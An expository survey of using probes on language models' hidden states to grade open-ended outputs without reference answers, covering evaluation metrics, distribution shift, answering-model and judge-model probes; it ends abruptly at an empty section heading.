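# Grading open-ended model outputs from internal states without reference answers, and how it holds up under distribution shift

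## What it means to grade without an answer key

Language models write summaries, legal analyses and factual descriptions for which nobody has an answer key. One way to grade these outputs is with a probe, a small classifier that estimates whether a text is correct from the numbers a model computes while writing or reading it. Researchers train the probe on outputs whose correctness they know, then apply it to outputs nobody has checked. This adds little computation, because the model produces the numbers whenever it runs. But it requires access to the model's internals, so most published evidence concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

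Suppose a user asks a model to describe Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, and gets four paragraphs on its location, population, history and economy. The description may contain twenty claims, and the user doesn't know which are wrong. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) uses this town to show how false statements arise. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. The names of many African countries begin with "the republic of", so a model is likely to write those words in a sentence about an African town. Morocco is not a republic, so any country the model names next makes the sentence false; in the paper's example, it writes Niger. Similarly, a model that has written "Tiztoutine has a population of" must then give a number, whether or not its training data included the town's population.

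A program can grade a trivia question by comparing the output with a trusted reference, or gold answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, graded the trivia dataset TriviaQA by comparing strings, and put ten worked examples into each prompt so that the answers almost always had the right format. Open-ended outputs, such as a description of a town, have no right format. Measures of word overlap are more lenient, but they give a high score to an output that differs from the gold answer only by a "not", as Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*. Giving a low score to a good answer because it is worded differently is just as common an error. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, notes that two legally adequate solutions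 may differ substantially in wording. String comparison and word overlap also both require a reference, and freely written text is new each time, so human annotators have to start again with every output.

Even when a reference answer exists, it can mislead. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied the information shown to a judge model (a model prompted to assess an output). A reference helped on questions with a single answer, but on news summarization, adding a correct reference summary to the source article removed most of the benefit of showing the article.

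### From hidden states to a score

Each layer of a language model computes a vector of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, have 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a text of 500 tokens produces 16,000 hidden states. The builder of a grader reduces these to a single vector h for the whole output by picking one layer and either using the hidden state of one token, often the last, or averaging over several tokens.

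The simplest probe turns h into a score between 0 and 1:

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid maps 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88 and −2 to 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score rises as h lies further along it.

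To fit the probe, a researcher collects outputs whose correctness is known and labels the correct ones y = 1 and the incorrect ones y = 0. The researcher then runs the model over them, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until p is close to y. Some researchers minimize the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], and others minimize the squared error, (p − y)², whose average is the Brier score. The model stays unchanged. Once fitted, the probe can grade a new output using only that output's h.

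The grader still needs gold answers, but only for its training set. Its accuracy on unchecked outputs depends on h having the same relation to correctness there as on the checked outputs. This is the method's weak point, since probes often lose accuracy on new data.

### What the score predicts

The label y determines what p means, and published graders use different labels under similar names. The most direct label is whether the output is correct. For the description of Tiztoutine, y = 1 if its claims are true.

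A second kind of label records whether a judge model's verdict is right. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) train a probe on the judge's hidden states to predict this label, with y = 1 for a right verdict. If the description is false and the judge outputs "false", then y = 1 even though the output is wrong. When the verdict is yes-or-no, the probe's probability is easy to convert into the probability that the output is correct. If the probe gives a probability of 0.9 that a verdict of "false" is right, the output has a 0.1 chance of being correct. A verdict comparing two outputs doesn't establish whether either is correct, because the judge may rightly prefer the better of two descriptions that both put the town in the wrong country.

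Other graders aim to predict the rating a person would give. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares scores from inside judge models with preferences and five-point ratings from people or from GPT-4. A rater who has never heard of Tiztoutine might give a 4 to a fluent, well-organized description that puts it in the wrong country. For a poem or a piece of advice, such a rating may be the only label available, but it doesn't measure truth. A single study can also mix the two kinds of label. Close to half of the training data of Radharapu and colleagues consists of human preferences, and for that data a verdict counts as "right" if it agrees with what people preferred.

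### Measuring the grader

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Suppose three correct outputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct output with an incorrect one, and the correct output scores higher in five of them, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by ten would not change it.

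Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a grader is well calibrated, about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the outputs into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. If 60 outputs average 0.9 but only 45 of them (75%) are correct, and 40 outputs average 0.3 with 12 correct (30%), then ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The result depends on how the bins are drawn. Radharapu and colleagues use bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each, so figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

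A grader can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. If 60% of outputs are correct and the grader gives every one of them 0.6, its ECE is 0 but its AUROC is 0.5, so it is useless for finding errors. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier had the opposite problem on 245 sentences generated by OPT-6.7b. Using the model's 28th layer, it reached an AUROC of 0.76 but labeled only 64% of the sentences correctly, because its scores were too high for a cut-off of 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new cut-off of about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest was 71%. The scores already ranked the sentences usefully, but choosing the cut-off required fresh labels, which a user without an answer key doesn't have.

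AUROC needs a yes-or-no label. Long outputs tend to be partly right, and the threshold that turns a quality score into "correct" or "incorrect" has, as Vashurin and colleagues complain, been "quite arbitrary in the literature". The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) avoids the threshold. One removes outputs starting with the least trusted, tracks the average quality of what remains, and compares the area under that curve with the areas for random removal and for perfect removal:

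PRR = (area for the grader − area for random) / (area for perfect − area for random)

For example, a grader ranks four outputs whose qualities, from most to least trusted, are 1, 0, 1 and 0. Their average quality is 0.5 at first, then 0.67, 0.5 and 1 as the least trusted remaining output is removed at each step. The mean of these four averages is 0.67, compared with 0.79 for a perfect order and 0.5 for a random one. The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is therefore (0.67 - 0.5) / (0.79 - 0.5) = 0.17 / 0.29, or about 0.57. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and a negative value means that the grader removed good outputs faster than chance would.

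### What a grader has to beat

Training a probe makes sense only if it does better than methods that need no training, such as prompting a judge model for a verdict. Without a reference answer, the ratings judge models give are noisy. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, ten times each with random sampling, and even the most consistent judges gave their most frequent rating in only 70 to 80% of the runs. The ratings also cluster near the top of the scale, which produces many ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the response that GPT-4 preferred higher in 50.1% of pairs and rated the two responses equally in another 42.5%. Radharapu and colleagues report that when judges give a confidence level with their verdict, it is usually too high.

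A strong judge model can still grade more accurately than a classifier that reads internal states. When Azaria and Mitchell asked GPT-4 whether each of their 245 sentences was true or false, it labeled 84.4% correctly, compared with 71% for their classifier. The classifier was reading a much weaker model, so the comparison does not settle which method is better in general, but GPT-4 was the better choice for a user who only wanted the grades.

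The other rival is the sequence probability baseline, which the papers abbreviate MSP. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole output:

P(output | question) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token L | all earlier tokens)

An answer can be graded by the probability the model gave it, which is the product of its token probabilities, because a model tends to give low probability to its own guesses. This requires no computation beyond the original run. But the product shrinks as the answer gets longer, whatever its content. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003. The product also depends on how common the words are. In Azaria and Mitchell's examples, OPT-6.7b gave "The Earth is flat" a probability more than ten thousand times that of "The world is round and rotates", while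 their classifier scored the first sentence 0.03 and the second 0.62. Misspelling a name in a true sentence about a basketball player cut the sentence's probability by a factor of more than a hundred billion.

These distortions matter less for short answers. When Vashurin and colleagues grouped outputs by length, the baseline's PRR fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those above 210. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, found a sharper contrast with Llama-3.1-8B. The baseline averaged 0.57 over three datasets of short answers, not far below the 0.63 of the best probes tested in distribution (on new items from the same source as their training data). On three datasets of long outputs, the baseline scored −0.01 and the best probe 0.32. The case for training a probe is therefore much stronger for long text, if suitable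 training data exist. Of the earlier papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed, 46% included no strong untrained baseline, and a good result in such a paper may be no better than what token probabilities would have given without training a probe.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a grader learned from and the data it has to grade. It takes several forms:

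- The dataset changes but the kind of question does not, as when a probe trained on TriviaQA grades answers to science questions.
- The task changes, for example from answering questions to summarizing news.
- The answer format changes, from a multiple-choice letter or a single name to several paragraphs.
- The difficulty changes, so that a model which got most of the training questions right now gets most of them wrong, or the other way round.
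- The model that wrote the output changes, as when a judge's probe, trained on answers from a few models, has to grade answers from another.

In practice these changes occur together. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) train probes on short benchmark answers and apply them to single claims inside texts of up to 512 tokens about people, cities, films and other subjects. This changes the task, format, domain and unit of annotation at once, and someone checking the description of Tiztoutine would face roughly the same situation. Stacey and colleagues use five settings, each with 1,800 training examples, ranging from no shift to training on a single dataset from a different task. They concede that changing the task usually also changes the length, domain and difficulty, so a fall in PRR from one setting to the next shows that something in the shift hurt performance,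 but not what. Papers also differ in what they mean by "out of distribution", and no two papers that Stacey and colleagues surveyed had tested on the same combination of datasets.

### Origins

This line of work goes back to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer a question, then measured the probability they gave to "True" when asked whether the answer was true. They also trained an added output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly, but they fine-tuned the whole model along with it rather than probing an unchanged model. Later that year, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues fitted a linear probe without labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Across five models and ten datasets, the probe answered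 yes-or-no questions with 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias and 83.7% for a classifier trained with labels on the same hidden states. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, SAPLMA, is trained with labels and uses a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of a linear probe. They wrote or generated 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements, then trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. With the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2-7b, while prompting OPT-6.7b with a few examples gave 54%. When they shuffled the labels at random, the network fitted only 62.5% of its training data instead of 86.4%, which suggests that it had been using real structure in the hidden states and not just memorizing statements. SAPLMA is still a standard baseline,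 and when Stacey and colleagues compared trained probes in 2026, they judged this simple design, applied to a middle layer, the strongest on new data.

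## Reading the answering model's own hidden states

A grader can look for signs of an error in the hidden states of the model that made it. This approach needs no second model, and the grader can use what the answering model computed about the question as well as the text it wrote.

### The procedure

Building and using such a grader takes seven steps:

1. Collect questions with gold answers. The model should get a good share of them right and a good share wrong, because the probe needs examples of both.
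2. Have the model answer each question, once or several times.
3. Label each output by comparing it with the gold answer.
4. Store the hidden states at several layers and token positions. If nobody saved them during generation, running the question and output through the same model again reproduces them.
5. Fit a small probe for each combination of layer and position, compare the probes on held-out questions, and keep the best combination.
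6. Test that probe on questions that played no part in the choice.
7. Score new outputs from the hidden state at the same layer and position.

The results depend partly on how a study treats refusals and which layer it probes. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) leaves out refusals because they are easy to recognize. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, which probably raises its AUROC because its probe gives such answers the lowest scores. In step 5, the best layer is usually in the middle or later part of the network, but the layer that does best on familiar questions may not do best on new ones.

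### Which token to read

Each hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so the position a probe reads limits the information it can use. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Connecticut and the model answers that it is Hartford, calls it an iconic city, and continues for a few sentences, a probe that reads the hidden state at "Hartford" can't use anything the model writes after that word.

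The model processes the last token of the question before it writes its answer. The hidden state at that token may reflect how well the model knows state capitals. But if the model samples its answers at random, this hidden state is the same whether the model goes on to write "Hartford" or "New Haven".

Orgad and colleagues proposed reading the exact answer tokens, here "Hartford". They define these as the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. At this point the model has processed both the question and its chosen answer. The drawback is that someone has to find these tokens, which Orgad and colleagues did with a second, instruction-tuned model. Some outputs, such as a four-paragraph description of Tiztoutine, have no single exact answer.

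The hidden state at the last token of the response can draw on the whole text, so many researchers use it. But the model computes this state to predict what comes next. If a response names Hartford and then describes its museums for several sentences, the state may retain little about whether Hartford was the right city. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* proposes the last token of the first sentence as a compromise, because models often give the answer there and finding that token doesn't require a second model.

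An average over the response includes every token and also needs no search, but it dilutes local errors. A wrong two-token name in a 500-token text directly contributes only 0.4% of the average.

Orgad and colleagues compared three of these positions on ten datasets, without restricting the length of the models' answers. The table gives AUROC for two models on trivia, Winobias (which tests whether a model correctly identifies whom a pronoun refers to) and mathematics. The last two rows need no probe. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.

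| Method | Mistral 7B: trivia | Winobias | Math | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Winobias | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Probe, last response token | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
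| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The exact answer is the best position to probe in every column, although for Llama 3 on trivia it beats the last token by only 0.02. The signal is strong right after the question, fades as the model writes, peaks at the exact answer and rises again toward the end. The probe at the exact answer can also distinguish between answers to the same question. When Orgad and colleagues used it to choose among 30 sampled answers, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions where the model had no consistent preference for the right answer.

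Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, used 12 models and four datasets to investigate where the signal at the exact answer comes from. They stopped the answer tokens from drawing on the question's key words and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. It changed for some answers, so the probe had been relying on information from the question. For others it hardly changed, even when they deleted the question and ran only the answer through the model. Answers whose score depended on the question were more often correct and concerned better-known subjects. So for a place as obscure as Tiztoutine, a probe is more likely to be responding to something in the answer itself than to anything the model has stored about the town.

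In two studies of other settings, averaging or otherwise combining hidden states across many tokens worked better than reading them at a single fixed position. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses observer models to read text that another model wrote. Averaging over the response gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.80, compared with 0.63 to 0.70 for the second-to-last token and about 0.52 for the end of the prompt. The end of the prompt did much better in Orgad and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because an observer's hidden states contain little information about what a different model can answer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies answers of about 740 tokens and counts an answer as hallucinated if at least 10% of the names and other entities checked in it lack support. Four detectors that combine many positions outperformed three probes at fixed positions. On the smaller of two Llama models,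 taking the maximum over tokens beat taking the mean, as expected if errors are concentrated in a few tokens.

### Predicting success before the model answers

A probe on the hidden state at the end of the question can predict an error before the model starts its answer. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), such a probe predicts whether the program the model is about to write will pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.66 from prompt length alone.

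Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues carried out the broadest test of this position, on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used one of the simplest possible probes. It averages the hidden states of questions the model answered correctly and those of questions it answered incorrectly, and takes the difference:

w = μ(correct) − μ(incorrect)

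score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖

Here m is the midpoint between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0) and m = (2, 1), and a new question with h = (2.5, 4) scores 0.5. The score is positive, so the question lies on the "correct" side. The second number has no effect because it is the same in both averages.

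The researchers used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model, fitted the direction on other TriviaQA questions, and applied it to five more datasets. They compared it with the confidence each model stated when asked, and with a classifier that used only an embedding of the question, produced by a separate OpenAI model. The ranges below are AUROCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Direction from trivia | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
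|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the direction for five of the six models, so one can predict many failures from the wording of the question alone. On the other factual datasets, the direction was nearly always better, which suggests that it captures something about the model that carries over from one topic to another. The direction gave good results with as few as 160 examples.

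Directions fitted on trivia failed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where they classified 50% of cases correctly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that factual recall and arithmetic reasoning may have separate correctness directions. But the trivia directions carried over well to sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone cannot explain the failure. A likelier explanation is that word problems take several steps, and the model has not written any of them down when it reaches the end of the question. Directions fitted on GSM8K itself classified 65 to 67% of cases correctly, so the hidden states at that point already contain some information about whether the answer will be correct.

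The ranking also transferred better than the cut-off. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction ranked questions about cities with an AUROC of 0.84, but its accuracy was 50% with a cut-off chosen on trivia. A direction and cut-off fitted on the city questions reached 77% accuracy. Directions fitted on the smaller datasets were mostly orthogonal, which suggests that some captured peculiarities of their dataset.

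The score may measure familiarity more than correctness. Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. One of the highest-scoring errors was for A. A. Milne, whose birth year the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882. The probe read the hidden state before the model wrote a year, so Milne's score would have been the same if the year had been right.

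Any probe that reads only the question has this limitation, because it gives every answer to that question the same score. Suppose a model answers an easy question ten times and is right nine times, then answers a hard one ten times and is right once. A probe scores the easy question 0.9 and the hard one 0.1. Of the 100 ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, the correct answer scores higher in 81, the two tie in 18 because they answer the same question, and the correct answer scores lower in one. If a tie counts as half, AUROC is 0.90. Within either question, however, all the scores are equal, so the probe cannot separate correct answers from incorrect ones and the within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) proves this for question-only scores in general.

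### LiLaVe: grading worked solutions

For reasoning tasks, hidden states from the end of a worked solution are more promising. *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski et al., 2025) introduces LiLaVe, which uses these states to grade solutions to mathematics problems. It takes the hidden states of the last 16 tokens at five layers, or 80 per solution. A classifier made of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, scores each state separately, with the layer and token position as additional inputs. LiLaVe then averages the 80 scores.

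For each benchmark, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer 1,000 training questions at five temperatures, or levels of randomness. This produced 5,000 solutions and 400,000 labeled hidden states. The label depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by faulty reasoning counts as correct. On GSM8K, training on solutions sampled at higher temperatures improved the grader, possibly because they include both right and wrong solutions to the same question.

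Piotrowski and colleagues compared LiLaVe with the model's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, with the summed log-probabilities of the last few tokens, and with two verifiers. Each verifier is a full 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on more than 250,000 examples. The figures are AUROCs.

| Benchmark | LiLaVe | Stated confidence | Token probabilities | Verifier 1 | Verifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
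| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K with altered details | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The same with two added clauses | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Linear equations | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe beats stated confidence and token probabilities in every comparison, and it roughly matches the verifiers with a small fraction of the compute. It had the advantage of training on the same benchmark or a closely related one. Still, a LiLaVe trained on linear equations reached 0.75 on GSM8K, and one trained on competition problems reached 0.72. Both are well above the 0.50 to 0.60 that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' question-only probes scored, which suggests that reading the hidden states after the model has reasoned helps, though the prompts and classifiers also differed. Transfer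 sometimes failed here too. The version trained on competition problems scored only 0.53 on linear equations. LiLaVe also scored 0.53 on competition problems when the answering model was Gemma 2 2B, probably because that model solved only about 5% of them, which left too few correct examples to learn from.

A more recent verifier, *HSRM* (2026), has two million parameters and reads hidden states at the boundaries between reasoning steps.

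### What a probe adds to asking the model

Asking a model how confident it is doesn't require access to its hidden states, so a probe has to do better than the model's stated confidence. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, using two reasoning models and four sets of factual questions. Their probe read the hidden state between the end of the reasoning and the answer. Although trained only on TriviaQA, it beat stated confidence in all 24 comparisons of calibration error, AUROC and Brier score, and its calibration error was 5 to 38 times lower. On EntityQuestions, where Qwen3-14B was right 27% of the time, calibration error was 0.53 for the model's stated confidence and 0.01 for the probe. The probe was much weaker at ranking different answers to the same question, with a within-problem AUROC of about 0.65.

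Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found smaller gains with five open models. Probes applied after the model had answered had a higher AUROC than the model's stated confidence, by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic.

Stated confidence may measure something other than the likelihood that an answer is correct. *Not One Belief* (2026) reviews experiments by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence, and then decided whether to submit the answer or abstain. Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness. Rescaling the confidence numbers can correct for general overconfidence, but it cannot add missing information about correctness.

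A probe's advantage over the model's output probabilities is less certain. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from their premises. The model answered yes every time, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. However, the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" already gave 0.89, and moving the cut-off on that difference raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's lead in AUROC shrank to less than 0.01.

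When models in the same study wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness better than the probe did. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 0.95 for the text features and 0.82 for the probe, under the stricter of two labeling rules. The models' errors were often unfinished fragments, which a reader can spot from the text alone.

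Orgad and colleagues' results are more favorable to probes. At the exact answer, the probe beat the lowest logit by 0.04 to 0.39 in the six comparisons above, but it rarely did better than the logit when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another. There is therefore strong evidence for using a probe over stated confidence, but the evidence for using one over token probabilities is mainly limited to questions like those it was trained on.

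### Access

Some commercial interfaces provide token probabilities, but they generally don't provide hidden states, so Kale could test GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only on stated confidence. Only the developer of a closed model can use a probe on it, but the developer can pass some of the benefit on to users. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to state the probe's score as its confidence, so users need only the model's text. The fine-tuning cut calibration error on unfamiliar datasets from 0.54 to 0.11.

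Someone who has only the answering model's output text can run it through an open model and read that model's hidden states instead. Piotrowski and colleagues tested this on solutions written by Phi-3.5-mini. A LiLaVe reading Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states scored the solutions with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.94 across the five benchmarks, nearly as good as the 0.78 to 0.96 from a LiLaVe reading Phi's own states.

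## Reading the hidden states of a separate judge model

The Llama model that scored Phi's solutions only read them as text. A judge model also gets an instruction, such as "Is this a good answer to the question?", so its hidden states can reflect an assessment as well as the text. In the second kind of internal-state grader, a probe computes the score from the judge's hidden state just before the judge would normally write its verdict.

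This design works for text from closed models or from people. The instruction can name any quality, such as fluency or helpfulness, and a separate probe can score each one. However, the judge has no access to what the answering model computed. If Tiztoutine never appeared in the judge's training data, the judge's hidden states are unlikely to show whether the population figure is right.

Radharapu and colleagues use the judge model's hidden states to predict whether its verdict is right, as do researchers who study models that judge code. Others use the hidden states to predict the quality of the output directly, as do reward models built on a frozen language model.

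### Three latent ratings

Girrbach and colleagues, whose judges gave unstable ratings and many ties, tested three ways of taking a score from inside the judge. For a probability-weighted rating, the prompt tells the judge to output only an integer from 1 to 10. The score is the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each:

S = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

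Suppose a judge gives one response probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 for the ratings 7, 8 and 9, and gives another 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Both responses tie at 8 if they are scored by the most likely rating. Their probability-weighted averages are 7.9 and 8.2, so the second response ranks higher by that measure.

A verifier-style rating is simpler. The score is the probability of "yes" when the judge is prompted to say whether the response is good. The first two ratings need only token probabilities and no training. The third is a linear probe on the hidden state at the position where the rating would appear, trained on responses labeled good or bad. All three always give the same score for the same input.

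The table shows accuracy at picking the preferred response, averaged over ten benchmarks, and correlation with ratings from people or GPT-4, averaged over seven sets of ratings. Prometheus is a model fine-tuned for judging. Girrbach and colleagues broke ties between stated ratings at random.

| Score | Pairs: Phi-4 | Qwen3 14B | Prometheus | Ratings: Phi-4 | Qwen3 14B | Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
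| Stated rating, 1 to 10 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Probability-weighted | 0.80 | 0.64 | failed | 0.59 | 0.29 | failed |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.76 | 0.78 | failed | 0.52 | 0.46 | failed |
| Probe | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

With all three judges, the probe is better than the stated rating at choosing between two responses. But it only matches the probability-weighted rating with Phi-4 and the probability of "yes" with Qwen3 14B. The probe is most useful with Prometheus, which did not follow the other two prompts. So the probe is a safe choice when a judge's output probabilities are unusable, but otherwise those probabilities may do as well.

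For Phi-4 and Qwen, the probe's scores correlate less with five-point ratings than the judge's stated rating does. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on good-or-bad labels pushes the probe's scores toward the two extremes, which lowers the linear correlation even when it ranks the responses correctly.

### Small judges

If a probe can recover what a judge fails to output, a small judge might be enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* with a method called INSPECTOR. Llama 3 8B answered questions from GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science). A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects, including logic, factual accuracy and fluency. The researchers ran the same rating prompts through four small models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and trained classifiers to predict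 DeepSeek's ratings from the small models' hidden states.

The training sets were small, typically with fewer than 100 answers per rating. The classifiers reached F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of about 50 to 60% on the five-point scale, and 80 to 90% when they only had to separate ratings of 4 and 5 from the rest. On most tasks, they scored more than 20 points higher than the same small models did when giving ratings in text. Averaging hidden states over all tokens worked better than using only the last token's hidden state, and logistic regression did better than more complex classifiers.

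Larger judges were not always better. On the fluency of MATH answers, for example, the probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 96%, while the one on an 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 93%. Because the labels came from DeepSeek-V3, these results support the conclusion that a small model's hidden states are enough to imitate DeepSeek's judgments fairly well. The probe also learns any mistakes in the labels, such as when DeepSeek misses an error in a proof. Li and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, that evaluating a text takes less capacity than generating one.

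### The gap between a judge's states and its verdict

The largest study of this design, *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), uses human labels. In it, 50 open-weight judges compared pairs of answers from LLMBar, a benchmark of instruction following. In LLMBar's adversarial split, the worse answer looks better. For instance, a long, polished answer may ignore the instruction while a short, plain one follows it.

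The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels 48.3% of the time, slightly below chance. Judges tend to favor an answer because of its position, so Mukherjee and Sitaram ran each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Agreement fell to 45.6%, because position bias had masked some of the judges' bias toward long answers. The same judges had a median agreement of 89% on the benchmark's easy split.

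Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained two kinds of probe on the judges' hidden states, also using both orders. The smaller one uses the logit lens, which applies a model's own output layer to the hidden state at an earlier layer to show which verdict the model would give if it stopped there. This gives the probe one number per layer, so for a judge with 40 layers it has 40 weights and a constant. It reached an accuracy of 0.758. The other probe uses the hidden states themselves, compressed to 48 numbers, and reached 0.846.

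These probes may simply have learned that shorter answers win on this benchmark. Always choosing the shorter answer gives 0.799, which beats the lens probe. To test this, Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features of the answers, such as length, position and formatting, and removed whatever a linear regression could predict from them:

h′ = h − (the value of h predicted from the nine surface features)

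The hidden-state probe scored 0.686 when trained on h′ instead of h, keeping just over half of its original margin over chance. A probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.507. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, the hidden-state probe scored 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict scored 0.482. The hidden states therefore contain information about which answer people prefer beyond the measured surface features, though an unmeasured feature could account for some of it.

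The gap between 0.456 for the verdicts and 0.846 for the probe overstates how much information in the judges' hidden states is missing from their verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained the probe on other pairs from the same adversarial split, so it could learn how this benchmark differs from ordinary ones, while the judges gave their verdicts without this training. A fairer comparison gives every method the same 256 human labels. Averaged over six judges and four benchmarks, the probe scored 0.682, a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position scored 0.617, and a majority vote over five sampled verdicts scored 0.581.

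Fine-tuning can make better use of the labels than a probe does. In a separate comparison with 256 labels, the raw verdict averaged 0.550, the probe 0.634, and judges fine-tuned through a small set of added weights 0.724. But fine-tuning all the weights of one 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels scored 0.659, below the probe's 0.753. Mukherjee and Sitaram had not tuned the training settings, however, and they don't claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general.

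### The surface-confound score

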